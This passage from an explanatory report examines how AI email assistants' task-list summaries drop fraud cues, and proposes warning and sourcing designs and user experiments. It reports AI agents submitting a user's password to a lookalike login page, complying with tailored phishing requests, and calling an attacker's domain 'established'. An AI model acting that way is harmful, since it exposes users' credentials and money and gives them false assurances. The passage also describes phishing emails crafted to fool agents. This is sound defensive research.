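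The explanations appear to have both saved time and improved accuracy, as a defender of summaries would hope. But all the participants had a background in computing and had just done a short tutorial on phishing. All five phishing emails were invitations to conferences or journals, and all five genuine ones were security notifications. If PiMRef was right about all ten, a participant who simply followed it would have scored 100%. Participants also had the whole email in front of them, so the study didn't test what happens when an explanation replaces the email.

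A much larger experiment tested whether language models can write such explanations. Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, compared five versions of a warning, assigning 150 people to each. Participants thought they were trying out a new email program. Two of the 14 emails were phishing, and anyone who clicked a link in either saw a warning with a short explanation, written by experts or by one of two language models. They could then go back or continue to the site.

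After warnings about phishing links, the share of people who continued ranged from 7.5%, with one of the versions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 14.6%, with one by Llama 3.3. No two versions differed by a statistically significant amount. Cau and colleagues conclude that a model can replace the experts without reducing protection, but with groups of this size, a real difference of several percentage points could go undetected. The researchers had also screened the explanations for invented content, whereas a mail program would show explanations that nobody had screened. One model they rejected had written that ".com" addresses typically belong to different types of companies than Amazon.

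Every group saw a warning, so the experiment didn't measure how much a warning helps compared with none. In an earlier study with the same emails, adding an explanation to a generic warning reduced the share of people who continued, from 20.8% to 11.8%. Wagner, Ampel and colleagues (2025) included a group without any prompt in *Email Phishing Prevention*. They report that prompts with an AI explanation improved people's accuracy by 10.1% and reduced some kinds of mental effort.

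In what may be their most useful result, Cau and colleagues deliberately showed participants a false warning about a link in a genuine email, and only about 10% to 14% continued to the site. People obeyed the false warning nearly as often as the correct ones, even with an explanation to read. The benefit of a warning therefore depends mainly on whether the software shows it for the right emails.

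### AI agents as phishing detectors

Language models are good at recognising phishing when asked to. Lee (2025), in *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models*, prompted four openly available models to act as security experts, and they classified 88% to 97% of emails correctly. An assistant asked to write a task list may not apply the same knowledge.

*1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) reports a test of eight models on office tasks that contained traps. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, opened a link to a lookalike login page, submitted the user's password, and only then pointed out that the domain was fake. Across all tasks, the models' safety scores ranged from 35% to 92%. With 1,200 words of general security guidance, the scores rose to between 95% and 99%, and Opus flagged the same link while summarising the inbox.

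This is encouraging, because the same model wrote a much safer summary after a change that takes almost no effort. But 1Password, which sells a password manager, designed both the test and the guidance. It also found that sensitive details buried in ordinary text remained the hardest to catch, especially when a model was summarising.

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, measured how much a model's standing instructions affect its decisions. Eleven models decided whether to open or block the links in 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under ten different sets of instructions. The table gives averages across the models for three of those sets.

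| Instructions | Phishing missed | Genuine emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

One model, GPT-4o-mini, missed under 1% of the phishing with one set of instructions and 97% with the efficiency instructions. These described an executive assistant whose main concern is to avoid delays, which is a natural way to describe an assistant that writes task lists. A company could therefore make its task list much less safe by changing a few sentences that users never see.

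More specific instructions helped in some cases. When Litvak told GPT-4o-mini to compare the sender's domain with the link's domain, the model caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the genuine ones. But it caught just 30% of a subset of phishing emails in which the attacker had used the same domain for both. It also blocked 72 of 100 extra genuine emails that linked to another company's site, as people do when they share a document.

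Those models are now old, but newer ones also vary widely. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) first gave six agents a sample of phishing emails from public collections, and all six handled every email safely. The researchers then generated emails adapted to how such agents behave. Against one set of these, four of nine further agents caught fewer than 10% and complied with more than 45% of the requests. The other five were much safer, and Claude Sonnet 5, one of the original six, caught every email in the comparison between those six. These catch rates may overstate how often the agents would warn users, because Tan and colleagues counted an email as caught even if the agent only archived or ignored it.

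Agents recognised urgency and appeals to authority more easily than requests that seemed to continue ordinary work. People have a similar weakness, since many don't check the sender's address when the name fits the context. Agents may therefore help least with the deceptive emails that people are also most likely to miss.

### How much evidence the list leaves out

Suppose again that 1 in 200 payment requests is a fraud, so the odds are 1 to 199. The email to Sam has a new bank account, a wrong address and a deadline. With invented values more cautious than those in the first example, let these multiply the odds of fraud by 20, 15 and 2. If the cues are independent, a reader who uses all three gets:

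odds from the full message = (1 ÷ 199) × 20 × 15 × 2 ≈ 3.0, or a 75% chance of fraud

The task list keeps only the deadline:

odds from the list = (1 ÷ 199) × 2 ≈ 0.01, or a 1% chance of fraud

The cues probably overlap, because fraudsters who give a new account often write from a wrong address too. If the address multiplied the odds by only 5 once the reader knew about the account, the full email would still give a 50% chance of fraud. A list that mentioned the new account but not the address would give about 17%, a gap so wide that the exact values hardly matter.

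Rewording the summary can't close this gap if the assistant works from the email alone. If a genuine email and a fraudulent one are reduced to the same line, even a careful reader of that line can't tell them apart. This is an example of the data processing inequality, a rule from information theory that processing a message can preserve or destroy evidence about where it came from but can't create any.

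An assistant can add evidence only if it has another source, such as old invoices, a supplier database or domain registration dates. Without one, it may guess. Litvak asked models to consider whether a sender's domain was well known, although they had no way to look it up, and GPT-4o-mini called an attacker's domain "established".

But 75% is what a perfect reader would conclude. A hurried reader who notices only the deadline would still estimate 1%, even with the whole email open. For that reader, a line that mentions the new account and the unfamiliar address could raise the estimate from 1% to 75%, even though both facts were already in the email. A reminder can help even without such facts. According to DeGroote School of Business, brief prompts work by reminding people of their goal to check, and *Does One Bad Phish Spoil the Whole Email Load?* (Sarno, 2020) found that tips embedded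 in the task could improve detection.

A warning is also a cue, so the same formula applies to it. With Litvak's security-first instructions, models flagged 93% of phishing emails and 57% of genuine ones. A warning at those rates would multiply the odds of fraud by only 1.6, raising Sam's estimate from 0.5% to 0.8%. Among 200 payment requests with one fraud, Sam would see about 113 false warnings and would soon learn to ignore them. At PiMRef's rates of 91% and 1.2%, a warning would multiply the odds by about 77 and raise the estimate to 28%, with two or three false warnings per 200 requests. Cau and colleagues found that people more familiar with the warnings were often more likely to click through them, which is another reason to keep false warnings rare.

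### How much a warning has to catch

Whether the list makes people safer depends on how many frauds they catch in total. The following numbers are also invented. Without a list, people properly study 70% of the original payment requests and catch half of the frauds they study:

caught without a list = 0.70 × 0.50 = 35%

With a plain task list, they open only 20% of the originals and again catch half of the frauds among them. For the other 80%, they have only the line to go on, and they catch 2%:

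caught with a plain list = (0.20 × 0.50) + (0.80 × 0.02) = 11.6%, or about 12%

The plain list loses about two thirds of the catches. Now suppose that some lines carry a warning, and that people who don't open the original catch 40% of the frauds because of it:

caught with a warning = (0.20 × 0.50) + (0.80 × 0.40) = 42%

This list is safer than the ordinary inbox, even though people open far fewer emails. To find the break-even point, let *w* be the share of frauds that people catch from the line alone, and set the two totals equal:

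0.10 + 0.80*w* = 0.35, so *w* = 0.25 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 31%

The list does more harm than good if people catch less than 31% from the line, at least when catching fraud is the only aim. The table shows how far changing each assumption on its own moves the break-even point.

| Assumption | Value used above | Lower value | Break-even | Higher value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals people study without a list | 70% | 40% | 12.5% | 90% | 44% |
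| Frauds people catch when they study an original | 50% | 20% | 12.5% | 80% | 50% |
| Originals people open with a list | 20% | 5% | 34% | 50% | 20% |

The second row's figure of half may be too high for well-written frauds, since people found little suspicious in the emails in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*. Participants in Zhuo and colleagues' simulated inbox avoided only about a third of the phishing emails. At that rate, the break-even point falls to about 21%, because a warning has to achieve less when people are worse at spotting fraud in the original emails.

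Even so, none of these changes moves the break-even point above 50% or below 12.5%. The share of frauds that people catch from the line could vary much more, because it is the share that the software flags multiplied by the share of those that the reader refuses to pay. In the experiment by Cau and colleagues, people turned back after roughly 85% to 93% of the warnings about phishing links. If people heeded 85% of the warnings in a task list, the software would need to flag about 37% of frauds to break even. But a few words in a list are easier to overlook than a box that interrupts a click. If people heeded only half of the warnings, the software would need to flag about 63% of frauds.

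Some of the agents that Tan and colleagues tested would fall far below either figure. If the software flagged 10% of frauds and people heeded 85% of its warnings, people would catch 17% of frauds, half as many as without a list. If it flagged 90%, they would catch 71%. The result therefore depends more on the software's detection rate than on anything else in the calculation.

People who get used to warnings may assume that somebody has checked an unmarked line, a form of automation bias, and then read the originals less critically. If they caught 30% instead of 50% of the frauds in the originals they opened, the total with the 40% warning would fall from 42% to 38%, still above 35%.

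The list's other effect is to save time on newsletters and meeting reminders, and people could spend some of that time on payment requests. If they opened 70% of those requests, the same share they study without a list, even a list with no warnings would do no harm. But a task list gives them little reason to open that many.

A buyer who wants to use the calculation should ask for the detection rate on recent, well-written frauds that look like routine work, and the false-alarm rate on the company's own genuine email. A score on old phishing emails is of little use, because all six agents that Tan and colleagues started with scored perfectly on those.

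## Write the summary so that source and doubt stay visible

Besides attaching a warning to some items in a task list, the assistant can name the sender, quote the sentence behind a request, state what it couldn't confirm, or keep a payment off the list until the user has read the email. Each option takes space or time, and each can fail. Researchers have tested versions of most of them, though usually in search tools, chatbots or ordinary inboxes rather than in task lists.

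### Name the sender and compare the address

The summary item for Sam's email should give the name the sender uses, the full address, and whether Sam has received email from that address before. The assistant has to check for earlier email by address rather than by name, since anyone can use the name Dana.

Email's basic protocol lets anyone send a message under somebody else's address, as Strain (2023) explains in *Evaluating the Impact of an Automated Email Analysis System on Phishing Susceptibility*. Mail systems now run authentication checks, which test whether a message really came from the domain in the sender's address. If an email fails these checks, its item in the summary should include that fact. If it passes, the item shouldn't present this as reassuring. Someone who registers a lookalike domain can pass every check, so a "verified" badge beside the false Dana's address would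 help the fraud even though it was accurate.

Displaying the sender's address may also help less than designers hope. *Presenting Suspicious Details in User-Facing E-mail Headers Does Not Improve Phishing Detection* (Zheng and Becker, 2022) compared people who saw full emails with people who saw only the headers that mail programs usually display, such as the sender and recipient. For most of the phishing emails, fewer than 30% of participants detected the fraud, whichever version they saw, and they did worst with the headers alone. A task-list item with an address added is similar to the headers-only version, because the reader learns who sent the email without seeing the email itself.

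A later study, *Checking, nudging or scoring?* (Zheng and Becker, 2023), suggests a reason for this result. 27 staff at the researchers' own institute worked through simulated Outlook inboxes and explained their reasoning aloud, believing they were trying out new email interfaces. One phishing email combined a professor's name with a Gmail address. Some participants who noticed the address called the email a scam, but others who noticed it were willing to do what the email asked.

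The participants all saw the same cue, but they had to guess what the professor's address should have been. An assistant can supply the comparison by writing, "This is the first email from this address. Dana's earlier emails came from a different one." The 2022 study doesn't rule out that this would help, because ordinary email headers don't include that history.

Zheng and Becker tried something similar, a button that listed earlier emails from the same address. The first versions also explained the sender's details and the links, which confused people, so the researchers cut everything except the list of past emails. Participants liked the list, and some already looked up earlier emails by hand. But 15 of the 27 didn't touch the button until the researcher asked whether they had seen it. A task list should therefore display the result without requiring a click.

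The comparison adds about a dozen words to the summary and requires access to old email. It is little help to a new employee, because every address is new to them. It is no help when an attacker has taken over Dana's real account, because that address has a genuine history. One participant in the 2023 study judged an email fine because "there is a history of that e-mail".

Strain went further and had software write a short report on each email, interpreting the sender's details, the links and other evidence. The 22 participants detected phishing with more precision and confidence, but Strain considered the study too limited to support further conclusions.

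### Mark quoted claims and link each detail to its passage

The sender of an email can make up the messages quoted in it, as in Forcepoint's forged thread. The item should make clear who is quoting whom: "The sender includes a message in which your chief executive approves the payment. That message isn't in your mailbox." The second sentence should report the absence without suggesting forgery, because a genuine forwarded message could be missing too.

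Each detail should also link to the exact sentence it came from, not just to the whole email. If the assistant merges the real Dana's invoice email with the false one, separate links would show Sam that the deadline and the new account appear only in the false one. The program can check that each linked sentence appears word for word in the visible text. That check would have exposed the amount that Gibney hid in an invoice email.

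The best evidence on whether links help comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions each, with answers from an imaginary AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | People who agreed when Theta was wrong | People who agreed when Theta was right |
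|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Links to sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Both | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Links made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. Explanations made them more likely to accept both. (Without links or explanations, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.) A task list should therefore use explanations sparingly. For example, "Northgate needs this before its month-end" would give Sam a reason to pay but no way to check whether it is true.

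Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. When the answer they were given was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% if they had links but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to click, which could explain some of the difference.

A larger problem with applying this result to fraud is that the source itself is deceptive. Theta's sources were mostly accurate web pages, which could contradict a wrong answer. Sam's item comes from the fraudulent email, which matches the item on the invoice, the amount and the deadline. A link to the passage protects the reader from the assistant's mistakes, but to protect Sam from the sender, the item also has to link to something the sender doesn't control, such as Dana's last invoice.

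### Write who is asking and who is unsure

"A sender using Dana's name asks you to pay invoice 4471" is a few words longer than "Pay Northgate invoice 4471", but it includes the source of the request. The wording should depend on what the assistant has found, because readers would soon stop noticing the cautious form if it appeared on every item. If the address matches Dana's earlier emails, the item can begin "Dana asks".

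A summary should also show who is unsure. When a supplier writes "I think we may have been paid twice, could you check?", the item "Possible duplicate payment" doesn't show whether the supplier or the assistant is unsure. "The supplier thinks it may have been paid twice and asks you to check" makes it clear that the supplier is. If the assistant has its own doubt, that belongs in a separate sentence, such as "I couldn't tell which invoice this refers to."

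US intelligence agencies have rules for a similar problem, because their readers also act on summaries of sources they never see. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. It also forbids combining a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in one sentence. Likelihood is about the event ("Northgate has probably changed banks"), while confidence is about the basis for the judgement ("our confidence is low because we have only one email"). Directive 206, on sourcing, requires analysts to cite their sources and describe anything that affects a source's credibility.

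For Sam's item, these rules would mean stating separately what the sender claims, what the assistant compared the claim with, and what it couldn't establish. But the directives are instructions for trained analysts and provide no evidence that the format improves anyone's decisions.

Directive 203 also assigns numbers to words, so that "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance. Other readers have no such table, but the choice of words still affects them strongly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases, and found rates of 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "It's most likely it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. The large differences are a reason for designers to choose and define a few phrases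 instead of leaving the wording to the model.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test, in which 404 people answered eight medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search tool that was wrong half of the time. In two of the groups, half of the tool's answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but").

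| Group | Agreed with the tool | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the tool (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Tool with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| Tool with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No tool | | 74.2% | |

People were significantly more accurate when the tool expressed doubt in the first person than when it expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt had a smaller effect that could be due to chance, although accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of doubt. But people also became less willing to use the tool, which gives vendors a reason to avoid such wording.

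The researchers had added the doubt at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. It still helped, perhaps because it prompted people to check. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search more often when an answer expressed doubt. For a task list, this suggests writing "I couldn't confirm that Dana sent this" rather than "The sender is unconfirmed", but that is an inference, because the participants were judging whether an answer was correct, not whether a sender was honest.

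One participant assumed that an answer was right if the title of a linked page agreed with it. People may read the label on an email link the same way. The label should show the sender's address rather than the subject line, because the sender can write anything in the subject line.

The assistant should also give a reason for its doubt that Sam can check, such as "I found no earlier email from this address". Several participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), another experiment with medical questions, complained that they couldn't tell how the system had arrived at its uncertainty values. Sam could make the same complaint about "72% confident".

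### Point out what doesn't fit

If a phrase is odd, the item should quote it. Quoting "My phone is down" lets Sam wonder why the sender would mention it, whereas paraphrasing it as "Dana is unavailable by phone" presents a suspicious claim as fact. The assistant can also mention how the email differs from earlier ones, for example that Dana usually opens with "Hi Sam". This would help a newcomer most, because they haven't had time to learn how Dana writes.

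Kim and colleagues found some evidence that people use signs of error when they can see them. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that work out to about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the result supports leaving a conflict visible when the assistant merges emails, for example by writing "Two emails about invoice 4471 give different bank accounts."

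A one-line item has room for only one or two oddities, so the assistant should choose those that are much more common in fraudulent email than in genuine email. In the invented figures used earlier, those were the new account and the wrong address, not the deadline. An unusual greeting is probably a weak sign of fraud, like the deadline, because genuine senders vary their greetings. It can be left for a longer version.

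Quoting gives the sender some control over the list. A fraudster could write "your director has already approved this" and hope that the assistant quotes it. The assistant should therefore quote wording that is unusual for the sender or discourages checking, and leave out unsupported reassurance. To compare style, the assistant also has to keep a record of how colleagues and suppliers write, and some of them may reasonably object to that.

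### Put the warning where the user acts

Zheng and Becker also tested two kinds of warning in their 2023 study. One was an orange banner above the suspicious email, with the question "Are you sure you can trust this e-mail?", a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and recommended actions. The other was a notice that a colleague had reported an email as suspicious, with a copy of that email in which the warning signs were marked.

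Most participants read only the first line of the orange banner, but the banner still made them look at the email more carefully. They tended to close or skim the colleague's report, partly because it wasn't clear which email it referred to. Asked which feature was most useful, nine people chose the suspicion score, seven the check button and four both. One chose the colleague's report, four liked all three features, and two liked none. These are opinions from a small study that wasn't designed to measure how many phishing emails people caught.

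Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019), in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, measured behaviour by asking 701 people to check whether the links in ten emails worked, without mentioning that three contained phishing links. Each group saw a different warning, or none. In two groups, the researchers disabled the suspicious link, so that people could continue only by clicking the real address inside the warning.

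| Warning | Phishing links clicked |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Banner above the email | 44% |
| Beside the link, always visible | 34% |
| Beside the link, when the pointer is over it | 30% |
| Beside the link, always visible, with the link disabled | 16% |
| Full page in the browser, after the click | 12% |
| Beside the link, when the pointer is over it, with the link disabled | 9% |

People who saw the banner hovered over the phishing links for longer than people who saw a warning at the link, apparently looking for the problem, but they still clicked more often. The warnings had little effect on clicks on genuine links. The task gave every group a reason to click, so all the percentages are probably higher than in ordinary email.

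In a task list, the user acts by pressing an item's button, such as Pay or Reply, so the words "new account" should appear beside that button. A general notice at the top of the list that AI can make mistakes is like the banner, but less specific.

### Hold back risky requests until the user opens the email

The disabled links suggest a stricter rule for requests that could do serious harm. The list would first show "Read a payment request in Dana's name", and "Pay invoice 4471" would become a task only after Sam opened the email. The rule should cover payments, changes to bank details, logins, personal information and files that leave the organisation. It depends on the type of request, not on how suspicious the email looks, so it still applies when the software fails to detect a fraud.

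Another way to slow people down is to add a countdown before the button works. Petelka, Berens and colleagues (2025), in *Restricting the Link*, compared the two methods with 1,320 people. Making people click the address inside the warning prevented more phishing clicks than a delay of two to five seconds, and combining the methods prevented even more. Some participants welcomed the delays, but participants also saw them as more restrictive. A designer who wants to use only one method should make users go through the relevant information rather than wait.

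*URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) describes a more demanding method. Before visiting a link, the user has to solve a small task about where it leads, for instance by picking from a list of addresses. Someone fooled by a familiar company name in the address will pick wrongly, which triggers a warning. Before a payment, the program could ask Sam whether the money is going to Northgate's usual account or a new one. People would quickly tire of such questions, so the method suits rare and expensive actions.

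The rule adds a little time to each request, so it shouldn't apply to routine items. It can also fail when the assistant doesn't recognise that a request is risky. For example, "Please update our details in your system" doesn't mention payment, but it could redirect every future payment.

Sam can also open an email without reading it critically, so it should open at the sentence about the new account, with the comparison beside it. Even a careful reader may not be able to tell from the email whether Dana wrote it, so the last step should be a call to Northgate on a number Sam already has. Zheng and Becker recommend that organisations set such conventions for urgent requests, which would also spare Sam the awkwardness of seeming to distrust Dana.

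### Clutter, habit and false alarms

All this extra wording could make the list as slow to read as the inbox. Suppose the assistant adds 25 words to each of 40 items a day. That makes 1,000 extra words, or about four minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. If four of the items are risky and only those get the extra words, the added reading takes 24 seconds. The other 36 need little more than a name and a link. The most important fact should also come first, because some participants read only the first line of a warning.

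Habituation, the tendency to stop noticing something familiar, is harder to prevent. Petelka and colleagues found that in most groups, people clicked on fewer phishing links as they saw more of the warnings, but nobody saw more than three. Cau and colleagues' results suggest that clicks could rise over months of use. A line such as "new account, first email from this address" changes with the email, so people should keep noticing it for longer than they would a fixed orange banner. This is an inference, and it holds only if such lines are rare.

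False alarms will happen, because Northgate may really change its bank and Dana may really write from a new address. "First email from this address" would still be true of an email from the real Dana, but "Probably fraud" would be wrong. People may also dismiss a score given without reasons. One of Zheng and Becker's participants, who was of Chinese descent, suspected that the software had flagged a scam email because it came from a Chinese company, and forwarded it to an assistant.

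People can also obey a false alarm. In the experiment with delays and disabled links, Petelka and colleagues put a warning on one genuine link, and the restrictions reduced clicks on that link as well. Similarly, a false warning on a genuine invoice could leave a supplier unpaid. False alarms can also weaken later warnings. For safety, the experiment's phishing links led to the real companies' websites, which could make the warnings look mistaken, and 131 participants said this had reduced their trust in the warnings or led them to click through later ones. If readers stop trusting a warning, it can fall below the break-even point even if the software detects most frauds.

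The opposite worry is that people will assume an item without a flag is safe. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, seeing doubt on some answers didn't make people noticeably more trusting of the rest. When the tool was wrong, people who never saw any doubt answered correctly 33.0% of the time. In the other groups, people who saw a wrong answer without doubt were correct 43.6% of the time if the tool's other answers used first-person doubt, and 32.8% if they used impersonal doubt. But half of the answers in those groups carried doubt. If only 1 item in 100 carries a flag, people could come to read much more into a missing flag.

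Zheng and Becker argue for highlighting signs that an email is legitimate, because most email is, and a tool that reacts only to phishing rarely has anything to show. They acknowledge that this could falsely reassure people when an attacker has taken over an account. A reasonable compromise is to write "Same address as Dana's earlier emails" without a green tick, and still require Sam to open the payment request.

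The list should also mention checks that the assistant couldn't make. If the bank details are in a PDF the assistant can't open, the item should include "I couldn't read the attached invoice." Google's exclusion notices do something similar for suspicious messages.

### The invoice item in three lengths

Suppose the false Dana's domain is "northgaate", with an extra "a". The shortest version would suit a phone notification:

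> Payment request in Dana's name, from a new address, to a new account. Read first.

The next would suit the task list itself:

> This email is worth reading first. A sender using Dana's name writes: "Kindly pay invoice 4471 (8,400 euros) to our new account by noon on Monday. My phone is down." The sender's address ends in "northgaate", but Dana's earlier emails came from "northgate".

The longest would appear beside the email when Sam opens it:

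> A sender using Dana's name, at "northgaate", asks you to pay invoice 4471 (8,400 euros) "to our new account" by noon on Monday. The email arrived on Sunday at 23:40 and includes the sentence "My phone is down." It opens with "Kindly", while Dana's earlier emails came from "northgate", arrived in office hours and opened with "Hi Sam". The invoice Dana sent two weeks ago lists a different bank account. I couldn't confirm that Dana sent this email or that Northgate has changed banks. I suggest reading the email and calling Northgate on a number you already had before you pay.

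A cue audit of the original line and the three new versions would give these results:

| Cue | Original line | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to pay | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Invoice number | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Amount | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Deadline | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Dana's name | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Lookalike address | Lost | Weakened | Kept | Kept |
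| Sent at 23:40 on a Sunday | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| "Kindly" instead of "Hi Sam" | Lost | Lost | Weakened | Kept |
| New bank account | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Phone out of order | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept |

The short version keeps three of the ten cues, one fewer than the original line. It is still safer, because it keeps the details Sam needs to decide whether to pay and omits the ones Sam would need to make the payment. It also leaves out the claim that Northgate is the payee, which the assistant had only inferred.

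The medium version quotes nearly the whole email because the email is only 19 words long, and a summary that included the warnings would be longer. Quoting also removes the risk that the model will tidy the wording. For a long email, the assistant would have to select which sentences to quote, choosing the one with the request and the one that fits least well.

If the fraudster had written from Dana's real email account, the short version would become "Payment request from Dana, to a new account. Read first," and the new bank account would still stand out. If the email didn't mention a new account and the changed bank details were only in a PDF that the assistant couldn't read, none of the three versions would contain that warning. Sam would have to open the invoice and compare its bank details with those on file to notice the change.

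## Test whether people still notice

A cue audit can show that a rewritten item keeps the lookalike address, but not whether Sam will notice it there. Testing this requires an experiment in which some people work from original messages, others work from AI summaries of the same messages, and researchers count the frauds and errors each group catches. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists the loss of traceable origin among the ways that working with agents goes wrong, but it doesn't measure how often people miss something as a result.

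### The nearest experiments

Microsoft came closest to testing this, in a trial of its own agent for sorting suspicious email. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group of 52 worked without AI, and another of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read its reasons. Each analyst's emails included a malicious one that the agent was falsely shown as having cleared. Bono invented that verdict and a plausible justification for it, because the real agent had made no mistakes on these emails.

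Among analysts whose job includes looking for phishing, those who saw the agent wrongly clear a malicious email missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those without AI. Some of the difference may come from the order of the emails. Analysts with the agent always saw the emails marked malicious before the rest, so the wrongly cleared one appeared in a long run of harmless ones, while those without AI saw the emails in random order.

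In the actual product, analysts never see the emails that the agent clears. Bono argues that this loses little, because analysts mostly agree with the agent. But the analysts without AI caught 83% of the same emails, so a company could also show analysts some of the cleared emails without the agent's verdict. That would take time and produce many false alarms.

The trial doesn't answer Sam's question, because the analysts could see the whole email and knew they were looking for phishing. The same is true of two studies of AI advice, in which the aid commented on the message but didn't replace it. *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (2025), with 489 people, found that advice about the specific email worked better than general advice, and that inaccurate advice could make people less accurate. *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection* examined language models as an aid for 295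 people judging spam.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through a chain of 100 AI agents, each told to share the important parts with the next, and gave people either the original or the final version. About 200 people took part for each type of text. After reading a news article about a library renovation, people answered 81% of factual questions correctly with the original and 42% with the relayed version. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councilman who had voted against the project. They rated their version as less informative, so they had some sense that it lacked detail. But when a cautious text about artificial sweeteners went through the chain, readers rated the result as more credible than the original (4.42 against 3.78 on a seven-point scale).

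Nobody in these experiments had to find a fraud or an error. A mail assistant also summarises an email once, not 100 times. But much of the loss came early, with half of the hedged phrases in the news article gone after one step.

*Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports an experiment by Etkin and colleagues on ordinary AI summaries, in which skilled readers understood the summaries less accurately than the original texts. If the same is true of email, Sam's experience would help less when Sam has only the list.

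### An inbox job with something wrong in it

The missing experiment isn't especially hard to run. Participants cover for an absent colleague and handle 60 messages by paying invoices, answering questions, booking rooms and forwarding files. Weidhaas and colleagues used a similar cover story for their simulated phishing attack. The absent colleague can also leave a handover note and a folder of old email, so participants can learn how Dana usually writes and which account Northgate uses. Without that history they would have no oddity cues to lose, and the test would make summaries look safer than they are.

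The researchers assign each participant at random to one of four groups.

| Group | What participants work from |
|---|---|
| Original messages | An ordinary inbox |
| Plain task list | Items such as "Pay Northgate invoice 4471 (8,400 euros) by noon Monday" |
| List with sources | The same tasks, with the sender's name and full address and the sentence that contains the request |
| List with sources and warnings | The same again, with a note when something doesn't fit, such as "first email from this address" |

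Every participant can open any original with one click. The product has to write the items, because hand-written ones would test the researcher's writing. The warnings should also come from the software the company plans to release, including its misses and false alarms.

Nobody should mention fraud to the participants beforehand. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield et al., 2016) found that people perform differently when they judge whether an email is phishing than when they decide what to do with it, and Sam's work is deciding what to do. Each person should also be in only one group. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative websites, had participants do eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent, without telling them the study's purpose. That design needs fewer people, but someone who catches a fake invoice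 in the first half will probably look for another in the second.

Three of the 60 messages are bad:

- a phishing email like the one from the false Dana
- an honest mistake, such as a real supplier billing 8,400 euros for an order of 840
- a misdirected request, such as a genuine colleague asking for the salary file because they confused Sam with somebody in human resources

The mistake and the misdirected request come from real addresses. A line such as "Same address as earlier emails" is true of both and could wrongly reassure people. A list could therefore help people catch phishing but make them more likely to miss other problems, and a test that planted only phishing would not detect that harm. The three messages should appear in random order. Participants who notice one may become more alert, so the main result is whether they flag the first bad message they come to.

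The researchers need to define the outcomes before they start:

- **Hit rate and false-alarm rate:** a message counts as flagged if the participant reports it, questions it or checks with the sender by another route before acting.
- **Harmful actions:** payments to the wrong account or of the wrong amount, and files sent to the wrong person.
- **Originals opened:** the opening rate, counting only originals that the participant opened before acting.
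- **Time taken:** for the whole job and for each type of item.

A message that somebody forgets to answer causes no harm, but it doesn't count as a hit, because the person may not have noticed anything wrong. Aalto University's *Emotions help explain why people click phishing emails* reports that some of the people in the simulated office neither noticed the scam nor clicked the link. People can also be suspicious and comply anyway, as Alice did. An "Ask a colleague" button would give people a way to respond when they are unsure. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, offered a similar choice, letting people keep an email, trash it or seek further information. A short interview afterwards, starting with general questions, can pick up suspicions that people didn't act on.

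Participants' results should count toward the group they started in, even if they ignored the list. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 387 of about 2,000 participants were wrong about whether they had seen an AI summary. The researchers kept them in the main analysis because real users vary in the same way and dropping them could bias the comparison.

### Sensitivity and response bias

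Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well readers tell good messages from bad and how suspicious they are. In this theory, each message causes some amount of suspicion, and readers flag those that exceed their personal threshold. Bad messages cause more suspicion on average, but some good messages cause more than some bad ones. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average suspicion caused by good messages and by bad ones. Response bias (c) is where readers put the threshold, and a higher value means they are less willing to flag anything.

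d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

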